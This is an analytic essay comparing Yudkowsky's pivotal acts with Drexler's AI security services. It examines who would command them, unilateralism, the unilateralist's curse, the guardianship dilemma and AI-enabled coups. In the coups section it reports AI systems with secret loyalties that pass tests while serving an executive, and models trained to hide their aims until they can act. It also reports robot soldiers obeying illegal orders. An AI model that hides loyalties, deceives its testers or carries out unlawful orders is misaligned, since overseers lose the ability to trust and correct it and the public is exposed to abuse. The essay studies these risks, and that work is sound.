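# Who directs AI security services: control, legitimacy and entrenchment compared with the pivotal act

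## Pivotal acts and AI security services: the two approaches

In writing on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal act is a single intervention by one actor, usually with the help of advanced AI, that is large enough to avert a catastrophe the world is heading toward. AI security services are AI systems that watch for, block or disable dangerous actors and machines, each performing a limited task on request. The idea of a pivotal act comes mainly from Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, proposed AI security services in a report for the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. They disagree about what advanced AI will look like, but both think it could be catastrophic, and both propose remedies that require more power than any police force or army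 now has.

### The shared fear

An AI system could do irreparable harm if its makers lose control of it, or if somebody uses an obedient system to attack everyone else. Yudkowsky writes mostly about loss of control, while Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, treats the two dangers together. Drexler argues that unless something constrains them, people will be able to build AI systems that are radically unsafe or serve abhorrent purposes. He counts the reckless builder as a "bad actor" along with the malicious one.

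Police forces miss some burglaries and banks write off some fraud, but protection against a system capable of killing most of humanity cannot tolerate failure, because one group needs to build such a system only once. The necessary chips and knowledge keep spreading, so the protection has to reach every country, including those whose governments want no part in it, and keep working as the cost of building such a system falls. Whoever supplies this protection must be able to find out what other people are doing with their computers and laboratories, and to stop them.

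### Pivotal acts

Yudkowsky defines a pivotal act as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. The definition appears in *Pivotal act*, an entry on Arbital, a reference website about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. The long time scale excludes curing cancer or making a billion dollars on the stock market, because AI development would carry on afterwards much as before. The entry compares AI development to dealing cards from a deck in which the aces are superintelligences, red for good and black for bad. A card that changed the remaining aces from 10 to 90 per cent red would be pivotal, while one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would be welcome but not pivotal.

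Some of the listed candidates for pivotal acts use no force. An AI might scan fifty human researchers and run them as software at 10,000 times normal speed, giving them about 27 years of working time per calendar day. They would still have to solve the alignment problem, but they would no longer be in a hurry. Another candidate is an AI that prevents the origin of all hostile superintelligences, ideally for a limited time and with acceptable collateral damage. It would have to operate in every country and laboratory, and most of the argument about pivotal acts concerns this type. Arbital lists a unified world government that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case.

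Researchers first used "pivotal" for any event that settled humanity's future, including an AI wiping everyone out. This left them without a precise term for the beneficial acts alone, and by late 2021 they had narrowed the word to those. The forum post *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* traces the term's wider use to 2020 and to the conversations that MIRI released in 2021, and suggests that most people learned it from context without reading the definition. Because the narrower definition requires a beneficial outcome, people can intend a pivotal act but cannot know in advance that they are carrying one out. If a team seized the world's data centres and then made a fatal mistake, its actions would not count as a pivotal act.

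The billion-year definition does not limit the number of actors, but people who use the term usually have in mind a strategy with a single actor. The AI researcher Andrew Critch describes this strategy and argues against it in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*. Under the strategy, one team with a safe artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with broad abilities at or above the human level, forcibly shuts down every other AGI project, perhaps without violence. Some people Critch knows propose this as a joke, and others propose it seriously.

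Yudkowsky's standard example of a pivotal act is burning all GPUs, the graphics processing units used to train and run large AI models. He imagines an AGI that builds microscopic machines to find and melt the chips. He does not recommend this and thinks it would be needlessly hard to do safely. He uses it as a slight overestimate of the force a real pivotal act would take.

He also claims that no weak act would suffice. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes the core of his reasoning. If an AI too weak to be dangerous could stop everyone else from building a dangerous one, people could probably do the same now without it. They cannot, because they face opponents of roughly equal strength who do not want to stop. Success therefore requires a system that can do things its operators could not have worked out themselves, so they can no longer rely on its weakness to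 keep it safe. Milder uses of AI, such as having a language model supply scientifically literate arguments in public debate, would leave a rival laboratory free to destroy the world six months later.

This is a strong argument against any one mild measure. It is weaker support for the claim that one actor must do the whole job, because it treats the others' opposition as fixed. Critch accepts the point about power and proposes dividing the work. He defines a pivotal process as one that brings about the same change of course through many institutions and states, each doing a part. For example, if a single institution imposed a worldwide network of devices that shut down computers running rogue AI, that would be a pivotal act. If several states and companies each designed, built or installed part of the network, that would be a pivotal process.

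### AI services

Drexler objects to a more basic assumption, that advanced AI will be one powerful mind with its own goals. He points out that in practice AI developers supply services such as translation, image recognition and search. He expects the range to widen until AI services can perform more or less any task people want done, including developing new services, a prospect he calls "comprehensive AI services". General intelligence would then be a property of the whole collection and the development process that keeps adding to it, and no single system would need to have it.

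Translation is his main example of a service that could be superhumanly good and still safe. The system takes in a text, returns a translation, and stops. Translating well may require deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it does not require money, influence or protection from shutdown, because none of those would improve the translation. By contrast, more resources and a longer life would help an agent pursue almost any open-ended goal. Developers can also freeze a service before release, so that it keeps working but stops learning, and test the frozen version at length.

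Larger tasks would combine many services. Drexler discusses the worry that an AGI agent told to cure cancer might steal resources or kidnap people for experiments. In his alternative, separate systems would model biological processes, develop techniques and help manage projects. Funders would still allocate money, regulators would supervise trials, and patients and physicians would choose treatments, all with better advice than they have now.

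A world with comprehensive AI services could still easily produce a dangerous agent, since building an agent is itself a service that somebody might order. Drexler argues that if strong services come first, people will already have superintelligent-level advice and defences when the first superintelligent agent appears. In the familiar scenarios, they face such an agent with nothing comparable on their own side. Much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky is about whether services or agents will come first, and it is not settled. Drexler later conceded that large language models, which can play the part of a goal-seeking agent when a user asks them to, suggest that general agents may be easier to develop than he had thought.

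### Drexler's four steps

Section 32 of the report applies the idea to security. Countries and neighbourhoods already depend on defensive services such as the police, military intelligence and arms control. Many of these defend by threatening. A state deters attack with weapons it could also use to attack, its neighbours arm themselves in response, and everyone may end up less safe. International relations scholars call this the security dilemma. Drexler envisages superintelligent-level services that would be impartial and genuinely defensive, and would guarantee physical security whatever hostile people or machines might want. He gives four steps towards them and sets aside the politics, but each step involves decisions that can't be made on engineering grounds alone.

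The first step is a set of simulated attack-and-defence design exercises. One group of AI systems, the red team, invents attacks, and a blue team designs defences against them. Drexler would have the simulated physics favour the attackers, so that the defenders could not rely on an enemy's technology falling short. He would also give the defenders as large an advantage in resources as they needed. The aim is to find the conditions under which a defence wins by a wide margin. A thorough search would require the teams to work out, at least as designs, nearly all physically possible technologies.

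The organisers have to tell the teams what counts as an attack. An engineered plague obviously does, but a large undeclared data centre or an armed uprising against a dictator is harder to classify, and the defences will reflect whatever the organisers decide. The organisers must also choose the margin of safety and decide who may read the results, which would be the best collection of weapon designs in existence if the exercise were done properly.

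**Deployment of defences in advance.** The services that come out of the trials are installed before the threat arrives, with more equipment and computing power than they should need. Drexler connects this with what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls differential technology development, which means speeding up protective technologies and delaying dangerous ones. At this stage, somebody must decide where the equipment will be and under whose law, who pays for it, which technologies to delay, and when to switch the system on.

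Drexler's claim that strong defences are possible depends heavily on preparation being unopposed. He also assumes that a civilisation can mobilise enormous resources for a goal this important. But a government that saw a rival installing superintelligent defences along its border might well oppose them, and preparation would then become another arms race, which is what Drexler wants to escape.

The services would continuously monitor what people are physically able to do. Drexler asks for enough information to set a reliable upper limit on the threatening capabilities of any potentially untrustworthy actor. That could mean knowing roughly how many advanced chips a company owns, or what a laboratory is equipped to make. The services would use the worst attacks from the design exercises to decide what to look for.

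He wants these upper limits to be reliable without being excessively conservative, but the two requirements conflict because an observer who cannot see inside a building has to assume the worst about it. More intrusive inspection lowers the estimate, while less inspection means more false alarms or stricter rules for everyone. Someone must decide how intrusive inspection should be, who is potentially untrustworthy (the prudent answer may include the governments that run the system), and whether anyone may use the data for other purposes, such as collecting taxes or tracking dissidents.

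The last step is continuing physical enforcement to forestall the threats that surveillance reveals. Crude measures might mean forceful interventions or tight limits on what people may own. Drexler expects well-designed measures to be milder and to fit local ideas of what is acceptable, provided the system as a whole remains effective. Effectiveness therefore takes priority where an acceptable measure would leave a gap in protection. Someone has to decide how much evidence justifies an intervention, whether the response is a warning or the destruction of a facility, and whether the owner can appeal.

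These decisions would often come long before the event. Earlier in the report, Drexler distinguishes tactics, where speed may force people to let machines act, from strategy, which people can decide at their own pace. He cites US nuclear strategy, which planners revised over decades but which still provides for an immediate and overwhelming counterstrike. An enforcement service could similarly carry out in seconds a policy that officials had approved years earlier.

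Surveillance and enforcement go on indefinitely, unlike a translation task, which ends when the text is finished. Each separate job, such as inspecting one shipment or disabling one machine, can still be a bounded task for a bounded system, but people have to give the instruction to continue.

### Decisive power

Decisive power is enough relative advantage to impose one's will on everyone else, whether or not one uses it. The AI risk literature calls much the same thing a decisive strategic advantage, which an Effective Altruism Forum entry of that name defines as a position of superiority that would allow an agent to achieve complete world domination. According to the entry, such an advantage depends on circumstances, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination may also be much harder than destruction, because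 a ruler may have to withstand every attack that others can mount, now or later.

Drexler makes the same point by distinguishing "superpowers" from "supercapabilities". Bostrom had used the first term for abilities that an AI might have in fields such as hacking, strategy or technology development. By his definition, an agent has a superpower only if its capabilities in the field substantially exceed those of the rest of civilisation combined, so at most one agent can hold a given superpower at a time. Drexler's supercapabilities are merely enormous by present standards. If one government had a program that could break into any computer now in use, and nobody else had anything similar, that government would hold a hacking superpower. If thirty governments had the program and had used equally good AI to rebuild their own computers, all thirty would have the supercapability but none would have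 the superpower.

Whether supercapabilities become superpowers depends on how they are distributed, which Drexler regards as partly a matter of choice. He does not assume the distribution will be even, because automated AI research could speed up so sharply that the leading developer gets far ahead of the second.

Drexler uses the distinction to argue that a rogue superintelligence would gain no superpower in a well-prepared world. The reasoning is sound about the rogue, but the definition also applies to the defenders. Drexler wants security services to have arbitrarily large advantages in intelligence gathering, planning and equipment over anyone who might threaten the peace. If one director (the person, state, coalition, firm or body whose orders the services carry out) commanded all of them, that director would come close to meeting Bostrom's test, and might pass it. The director's power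 would depend greatly on the kind of defence. Software that nobody can break into, or a vaccine that everybody has taken, gives its supplier little power over other people, but a worldwide system that can locate and disable any machine gives its director a great deal of power. The third and fourth steps describe such a system.

In a pivotal act, the team that controls the AGI is clearly in command, because it acts on its own judgement. In his four steps, Drexler does not specify who would be in command. Yudkowsky asked Critch who would run the proposed shutdown network, and the question applies equally to AI security services.

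## Whether AI security services escape the charge of unilateralism

One argument for preferring AI security services to a pivotal act is that they escape the charge of unilateralism. On this view, a pivotal act is wrong because one actor imposes it on everybody else, whereas many organisations would build and run AI security services, and people would choose what each service does. Drexler does not put it this way, but anyone who finds his world of bounded systems more acceptable than an AGI that burns chips probably believes something like it.

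The first premise needs a reason why it is wrong for one actor to impose a pivotal act. Critch gives several in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, mostly about what happens to a laboratory that plans to shut down its rivals. It might plan to hack their computers, destroy their hardware with tiny robots, run automated media campaigns to get them closed by law, or threaten them. It would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as adversaries. Critch expects other institutions to stop cooperating with such a laboratory and its own staff to grow suspicious of one another. If the team controlled a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before competitors could defend themselves. Rival developers who heard of the plan from departing staff would fear for their property and safety, and race harder.

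These are good reasons for a laboratory not to make such plans, but they do not rule out others making the same plans. Critch thinks humanity should develop the means to destroy computer hardware quickly and over a wide area in emergencies, such as an AGI leaking onto the internet or an irresponsible nation developing AGI unsafely. He objects only to AI developers planning to build these tools. A reader could accept everything he writes and still support force against a government that never agreed to it.

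### Four meanings of "unilateral"

An intervention can be unilateral because one party decides on it, because one party carries it out, because the people it affects have not agreed to it, or because nobody else can stop it. These conditions do not always occur together. A central bank governor may set interest rates alone, but under a law that parliament passed and can repeal. Thirty countries may decide together to invade another and share the fighting, though the country they invade has not agreed to it and cannot prevent it.

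| Case | Does one party decide? | Does one party carry it out? | Have those affected agreed? | Can anyone else stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory disables all AI chips | Yes | Yes | No | Probably not, once it has begun |
| One state runs the security services | Yes | Not necessarily | Its own citizens, perhaps; foreigners, no | Its own courts or legislature, perhaps |
| A treaty coalition enforces its rules against non-members | No | No | Members, yes; non-members, no | Members, if the treaty allows it |
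| Nearly every state agrees | No | No | Nearly all governments, though not necessarily their citizens | Depends on the terms |

A single state could easily satisfy the second premise. Dozens of contractors might supply its services, thousands of officials might supervise them, and allies might provide bases, but one government would still give the orders. Its citizens may have voted for that government, but a researcher abroad whose data centre the services disable has no more say than one whose chips a rival laboratory has melted. The researcher may still be better off with the services, because a government can order them to stop, compensate people for mistakes and change the rules, whereas a laboratory cannot restore melted chips. That is a reason to prefer the services, but it does not depend on how many people built them.

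A treaty coalition is less open to the charge of unilateralism, because many governments decide and each can refuse to join. The difficulty is with the states that do refuse, since international law does not generally bind a state to a treaty it has not accepted. The members can argue strongly that they are defending themselves, because a country that builds an AI capable of killing everyone imposes a risk on the whole world that others never agreed to and perhaps cannot stop. But if that were enough to escape the charge, a laboratory that burned its rivals' chips could escape it too. Self-defence may justify forcing a non-member to stop, but the coalition would still be acting without that state's agreement.

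Even among members, an agreement can be unequal. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on a proposed treaty, gives as one historical comparison the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it describes as letting the nuclear states keep their weapons while trying to keep everyone else from getting them. A coalition whose services relied on very advanced AI would make a similar bargain if it barred other states from building their own. A small state might sign mainly because it expected the coalition to inspect it by force if it refused, in which case its signature would be weak evidence of consent.

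The services come closest to escaping the charge if nearly every state agrees to them. Even then, some governments would be signing on behalf of people they do not represent, and a few would refuse. Theories of legitimacy differ on whether near-unanimity gives the majority a right to overrule the rest. Agreement at the start also does not guarantee that anyone can stop the services later, which depends on whether states can withdraw and who can switch off the equipment.

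The short argument therefore fails as it stands. Having many builders and operators changes who carries out an intervention, and sometimes who decides on it. But the people affected care mostly about whether they agreed to it and whether they can stop it, and AI security services can leave them as powerless to refuse or stop an intervention as a pivotal act would.

### The AI immune system

In *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch illustrates a pivotal process with a shutdown network he calls an "AI immune system". This network is close to what the second premise describes. Its devices would emit non-nuclear electromagnetic pulses, bursts of energy that disable electronics. The whole internet, including satellites and household devices, would also become much more secure.

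Critch claims that sharing out the work would be safer than a pivotal act, because the world would change piece by piece, and easier, because nobody would alarm others by preparing to transform the world alone. No laboratory would need to employ people willing to invade other companies' property for the greater good, who might one day leave with a thumb drive and turn an AGI on their employer. Critch admits the coordination would be very difficult and does not predict that it will succeed. He also leaves aside whether the immune system would be enough to make the world safe.

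In the comments on the post, Yudkowsky asked whether "way more secure" meant that superhuman AGIs had rewritten the world's computer systems. He asked how "the world global dictatorship running the electromagnetic pulse emitters" would monitor every computer, and what violence it would inflict on countries that refused. He also asked whether drones would kill the political leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He wrote that he had chosen "burn all GPUs" as his own example to be frank about how frightening such measures are. In his view, nobody can tell whether Critch has a less frightening proposal until Critch offers a less vague one.

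Yudkowsky assumes the dictatorship without arguing for it, and Critch's description would also fit a network in which each country owns and fires its own emitters. But Yudkowsky's questions are fair, and knowing who built the emitters does not answer them. A Japanese company could design the emitters, a German company manufacture them, an American company write the detection software, and forty governments install the equipment. If one control room could still fire them all, whoever ran it would have the power, and the manufacturers would have almost no say in how the emitters were used.

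If each government instead controls the emitters on its own territory, no outsider could use them to coerce it, but a government that was running the dangerous AI itself, or believed it to be harmless, could decline to fire. Another commenter asked what a system in the United States would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia. Operators who can override a foreign government have command over it where it matters most, but without that power the network offers no protection against some of the actors best able to build a dangerous AI. Requiring several governments to authorise an override would prevent any one of them from deciding alone, though together they would still be overruling the target government.

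Dividing the construction gives the builders some influence. A government can refuse to host emitters until it gets better terms or a switch of its own, and a supplier can withhold spare parts. This influence is greatest while the network is unfinished. It lasts afterwards only if the network still needs those suppliers, and a director with highly capable AI might learn to make the parts without them.

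An intruder might also take control of the immune system. One commenter argued that only computers could do so much monitoring, and that software complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be hackable. Another replied that engineers can make machines effectively unhackable by leaving out any ability to run outside code. But he could not say whether this would work for the immune system, because nobody had specified what it would look for or who would run it.

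### Acting when no competent collective exists

One reader of *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* objected that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. The reader wrote that people who talk about pivotal acts usually imagine a world in which they fear AGI and most other organisations do not, and that telling them the job belongs to the United Nations achieves nothing if they cannot persuade the United Nations to do it. Critch replied that developers will probably have surprising capabilities to demonstrate before they have AGI, and can use them to convince influential outsiders who had doubted the danger.

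Nate Soares of MIRI is less hopeful. In *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (So8res, 2022), he writes that he would like a healthy and competent worldwide collaboration to manage the transition to AGI, but that since none exists, preventing a catastrophe falls to whoever happens to be in a position to do it. He supports more modest efforts at coordination, but considers a single global project unattainable and doubts that a committee would design the future well.

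Soares agrees with his critics that a small group must not decide how the future goes. He wants the group to end the immediate danger and then hand the larger questions to some process that leaves room for moral growth. He points out that it would have been a tragedy if the Romans had fixed their morals in place two thousand years ago, and that the same is true of any modern society. He expects the group to keep its word. He argues that anyone who can align an AGI well enough to end the danger must be unusually competent and sane, and that the serious alignment researchers he knows of take egalitarianism and moral humility for granted.

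This limits what the group may do with its power, but the group would still decide and act without other people's agreement, and they would be unable to stop it. The evidence about alignment researchers is also of limited use, because executives, investors or officials may control the first AGI instead. It is also hard to keep an emergency intervention from shaping the future it protects, because the group would have to decide whose machines to destroy and when the danger was over, and those decisions would affect who was powerful when the wider discussion began.

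A director of AI security services could use the same defence in full. A government that installed surveillance despite its neighbours' objections might say that no competent collective existed, that somebody had to act, and that it would leave the long-term questions open. The strength of this defence therefore depends largely on whether states could in fact reach an agreement.

Two commenters on Soares's post disagreed about whether governance could move fast enough. One expected only a year, or perhaps five, between the first AI to match top human scientists and the point at which humans could no longer keep up, while most hopes for governance seemed to need closer to fifty. The other replied with examples from arms control. Theorists largely developed the ideas behind nuclear deterrence around 1960, and the superpowers reached an agreement in 1972. Britain proposed a ban on biological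 weapons in 1968, and states signed one in 1972. The New START nuclear treaty took about two years. These cases are good evidence that governments can move quickly when they want to, but weaker evidence that rivals would accept a system able to disable their machines, since the nuclear agreements left both sides armed and the biological weapons treaty has no inspection system.

Some people who share Soares's fears have since turned to a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites Yudkowsky on the danger of extinction, but proposes that states halt the development of superintelligence until developers can proceed safely. The proposal treats a halt as the only acceptable answer to the risk of an AI takeover. Such an agreement would forbid a laboratory from racing to build AGI first in order to shut down the others. The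 states enforcing it would still have to decide what to do about a country that refused to join.

### The unilateralist's curse

When any one party can launch a project that affects everybody, the most optimistic party decides whether it happens, so too many parties will act even if they all mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) compares this with an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who has most overestimated what the item is worth.

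Suppose that ten laboratories could each carry out an intervention that would do more harm than good. Each judges it independently, with a 5 per cent chance of mistaking it for a good idea. The chance that all ten judge correctly is 0.95^10, or about 0.60, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 40 per cent. That chance is just under 10 per cent with two laboratories and about 92 per cent with fifty. In general, if *N* actors each have a probability *p* of making the mistake, the chance that at least one acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

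The actors can correct for this without talking to one another if each asks what it should conclude from being the only one in favour. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious each actor should be in a simple model where the true value of a project and the errors in estimating it both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. Each actor should go ahead only if its own estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four.

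The correction matters for pivotal acts because they require a difficult technical judgement. Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin* that current techniques are not on course to produce even an AI that will almost certainly not kill everyone. If he is right, a laboratory that thinks its AGI is safe enough to burn the world's GPUs is probably mistaken, and the laboratory most confident in its own work is likely to act first.

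Requiring everyone to agree produces the opposite error. Suppose the intervention would be beneficial but needs the approval of all ten parties, each of which has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. The chance that somebody blocks it is about 40 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse, and mention the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example. Armstrong's *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) concludes that people who can block a project alone should raise their estimate of its benefits, just as people who can start one alone should lower theirs.

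Rules between these extremes make far fewer mistakes. If six of the ten must approve, the chance that they approve a harmful intervention is about three in a million, and the chance that they reject a beneficial one is about 60 in a million. But these figures assume that the parties err independently. Ten governments that rely on the same satellite images, or on the same AI system to interpret them, could all make the same mistake, and their vote would be little more reliable than one government's judgment.

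If a single director commanded all the AI security services, the unilateralist's curse would not arise in its usual form, since nobody else could act. Bostrom and colleagues note that even a rule letting the tallest person decide would remove the curse. They do not recommend it, because it would not protect against the tallest person's mistakes and few people would accept it. Concern about the curse can therefore favour a single commander, which is the arrangement that critics of unilateralism want to avoid. A single commander would also have many chances to make a mistake. A director with a 5 per cent chance of approving any given harmful operation has about a 40 per cent chance of approving at least one of ten, and permanent enforcement could involve far more than ten.

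Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their advice. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, the secret American documents on the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasizes this concession. But successful unilateral acts may be easier to remember, and others have failed, as when an Australian landowner released a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 and started a plague. Ellsberg's leak also differs from destroying people's computers, because he gave people information and let them decide what to do about it.

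Armstrong accepts the reasoning but thinks that institutions usually contain the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the harm. International projects generally go through long negotiations until every powerful actor at least grudgingly accepts the result and the weaker objectors are few enough to overrule. Armstrong expects the curse to matter most where society lacks such safeguards. Armstrong's example is future AI, which is new, under-regulated and capable of extreme harm.

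A vote also requires a list of voters. Bostrom and colleagues first suggest a majority vote among those able to carry out the project, then raise doubts about it. Two of three capable parties might approve something that almost all of the millions affected by it oppose. The capable parties may also be a biased sample, since others may have chosen not to acquire the means because they thought the project was a bad idea. A country that declined to build worldwide surveillance for this reason would have no vote on how others used theirs. Some capable parties should arguably be excluded too, such as a state that wants to vote but intends to ignore the result. A treaty coalition could reasonably exclude that state, but the state would then have no vote on the rules the coalition was most likely to enforce against it.

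## Why the problem moves to the people in charge

Much AI safety research is about whether an AI system will do what people want. If engineers solve that problem for AI security services, each service will perform its task, stop when told to and have no aims of its own. But a service that can track a stolen virus sample across borders can also track a newspaper editor, and it will do whichever its director orders. Better engineering would not protect the editor, because the service would already be working as intended.

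Researchers call an AI system "intent-aligned" if it reliably does what the person in charge of it intends. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, write that developers do not yet know how to build such systems, and that intent alignment would not be enough because the person in charge may be malicious or may not care about anyone else. Some safety researchers would therefore give AI systems moral limits that their users cannot override. Drexler relies more on narrow tasks and human oversight. He would also have AI systems predict which plans people would find objectionable, but whoever commissions a service can decide whether to include these predictions and whose objections count.

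### Drexler's concessions

Drexler accepts much of this. He writes in his preface that problems about what advanced AI systems might choose to do look relatively tractable, and that his work implicitly raises the question of what humans might choose to do with those systems.

Drexler also sees little pressure on leaders to hand strategy over to machines. An AI system that can make excellent decisions can instead offer a leader excellent options, and even a leader short of time can pick one by instinct. He predicts that senior decision makers will keep their authority unless somebody forcibly removes them, perhaps because more powerful people have stopped trusting them. This should reassure anyone who fears that machines will gradually take over, but Drexler does not explain how anyone would remove a leader who has no more powerful rival.

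Drexler allows that one AI developer could pull far ahead of the rest. His model is compatible with two responses from policymakers. They might welcome the lead because a single centre is easier to control, or they might divide complementary capabilities among several organisations, so that each needs the others and can see what they are doing.

He leaves open the largest political questions about his security services, including the rules for physical enforcement, the entrenchment of constitutional orders, which would make a system of government very hard to replace, and the variety of legal systems that could exist side by side. He also says the transition depends on the interests of powerful, risk-averse actors aligning well enough to produce outcomes most people approve of. Those actors would probably include the services' future directors.

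The safeguards that Drexler describes in detail mostly protect against machines. For example, one AI system might propose a plan while rival systems look for its flaws, since he thinks it would be hard for diverse systems to collude in deceiving people. This would give more honest advice to whoever directs the systems, even a dictator.

### The guardianship dilemma

Rulers have long had a similar problem with their armies. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to overthrow her, which political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev, 2015) cites a finding that coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. The paper nevertheless uses a simple mathematical model to argue that the usual account of the dilemma is flawed.

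In the model, a ruler gives a general an army of strength *S*, which combines its resources with his skill. Her own guards have a strength of 1. A coup costs the general *c* and succeeds with probability *S*/(*S* + 1). Whoever is then in power must face an outside threat of size *T*, which the army defeats with probability *S*/(*S* + *T*). Ruling the country is worth 1 to the general, serving the ruler is worth a smaller amount *b*, and defeat is worth nothing. Loyalty is therefore worth *b* × *S*/(*S* + *T*) to him, while a coup is worth *S*/(*S* + 1) × *S*/(*S* + *T*) − *c*. He stays loyal if

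*T* ≥ (*S*/*c*) × (*S*/(*S* + 1) − *b* − *c*).

McMahon and Slantchev draw their graphs with *b* = 0.25 and *c* = 0.3. A general whose army has a strength of 4 would succeed in a coup 80 per cent of the time. If the outside threat is also 4, he has only an even chance of surviving it, so a coup is worth 0.10 to him and loyalty 0.125, and he stays loyal. If the threat is only 1, a coup is worth 0.34 and loyalty 0.20, so he rebels. A serious threat keeps him loyal because he would still face it after taking over. When soldiers overthrew the president of Mali in March 2012, for instance, the country still had to deal with the Tuareg rebellion.

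A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always prevent a coup. She appoints the most competent general she can find, preferably from a group that already does well under her rule, and limits his army if necessary. With the same figures, she would ideally have an army of strength 3 against a threat of 1, but she keeps it to about 2.2 so that the general has no reason to rebel, which leaves the country less well defended.

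A ruler risks a coup when her general knows more about the threat than she does. If she believes the threat is small, she gives him a small army, which stays loyal but may lose to a large enemy. If she believes it is large, she gives him a bigger army, and he turns it on her if the threat proves small. McMahon and Slantchev conclude that coups result from this uncertainty, not from the need for a strong army alone.

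### When the guard cannot refuse

An obedient AI force will not try to seize power for itself, so a ruler no longer has to keep it weak for her own safety and can make it as strong as she can afford. Her subjects lose some protection as a result, because a ruler who feared her army also had less force to use against them.

The dilemma then arises between the director and everyone the services protect. The public, or a coalition's member states, are in the ruler's position because they pay for a force that could be used against them, and the director is in the general's position. McMahon and Slantchev did not design their model for this case, and the public cannot set a budget as precisely as the model's ruler does, but their formula still gives some idea of what might go wrong.

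As *S* grows, the threat needed to keep the general loyal grows without limit. With the values above, an army of strength 100 would need a threat of about 147. Drexler wants security services to defeat any attack with an ample margin of safety, so a director who commanded them would face a threat far smaller than that. The director would also know more than the public about the real danger, because the services would do the surveillance. This kind of uncertainty makes the dilemma hard to solve, and the director could exaggerate the threat to get a larger budget.

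McMahon and Slantchev assume that every general would take power if the odds were good enough. Many officials would not, even if they were certain to succeed. But a permanent security service would have many directors over the years, and people who want power are more likely than others to seek the post.

The model also leaves out most of the people a general would need. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, starts with the soldiers, civil servants and workers on whom even dictators depend, any of whom may refuse to cooperate. It argues that mature democracies rarely have coups because their soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. An officer planning a coup must approach colleagues who might report him, and an official who receives an illegal order can delay it or tell a journalist.

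This check often fails, since soldiers have carried out many terrible orders. The law can also leave them unsure when to refuse. *The Generals' Constitution in Extremis* (Maurer, 2025) describes the legal confusion that arises when a senior American commander defies an apparently lawful presidential order to use force in ways that might violate civil liberties at home. Even so, a leader who depends on thousands of people has to persuade or frighten most of them. If AI services replaced those people, the leader would need only the services to obey.

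### How one person could capture a security service

Forethought identifies three ways advanced AI could make coups more likely. Its analysis is about seizing a state, but all three could affect a security service.

Developers could make the AI openly loyal to one leader, putting that person's orders above everything else. This could start without anyone plotting it. In one of Forethought's scenarios, officials buy robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power, and the head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first, so the robots sometimes carry out his illegal orders. A government could easily buy an enforcement service in the same way. Anyone who wanted more legal checks would have to argue for a slower response during an emergency.

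AI systems could also have secret loyalties. They would appear to serve the government and pass its tests while working for somebody else, most likely an executive at the company that built them. Researchers have already trained models that hide their aims until they get a chance to act on them, although Forethought considers these early examples basic and easy to discover. Such loyalties might become much easier to hide once AI systems do most of the work of building new ones, because an executive could order one generation to build the loyalty into the next without any human employee knowing. In Drexler's world, services develop other services, so one compromised development service could affect surveillance, planning and enforcement together. If that service had built all the other AI systems, they would also be worse at checking one another, which Drexler expects diverse systems to do.

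The remaining danger is that only a few people might have access to the strongest capabilities. Drexler's design exercises would create this problem even if everyone behaved well, because a small group would have to keep the resulting weapon designs secret. Forethought expects company heads and senior officials to demand access without the usual monitoring, citing productivity or national security. They could then use the designs to break into others' military systems or build new weapons. They might not need to control a whole army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other units from intervening.

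Forethought stresses that these dangers depend on AI far more capable than the systems of 2025, and that the first two also require governments and armies to use it widely. Drexler's security services would meet both conditions.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

One proposed remedy would restore some of the human power to refuse. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, argue that AI agents in government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. They call agents without this limit "AI henchmen" and warn that a government staffed largely by henchmen would be much more prone to abuse and tyranny.

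Earlier legal scholars doubted that programmers could translate loosely worded laws into code. O'Keefe and colleagues reply that language models can already read statutes and court decisions directly, and that future agents could look up changes in the law or consult a lawyer in a hard case. According to the workshop proceedings, GPT-3.5 earned nothing higher than a B in law school exams in 2022, while o3, another OpenAI model, earned several A+ grades in 2025. Taking an exam is much easier than assessing a disputed order from a head of state, but these results make it harder to dismiss the proposal as technically impossible.

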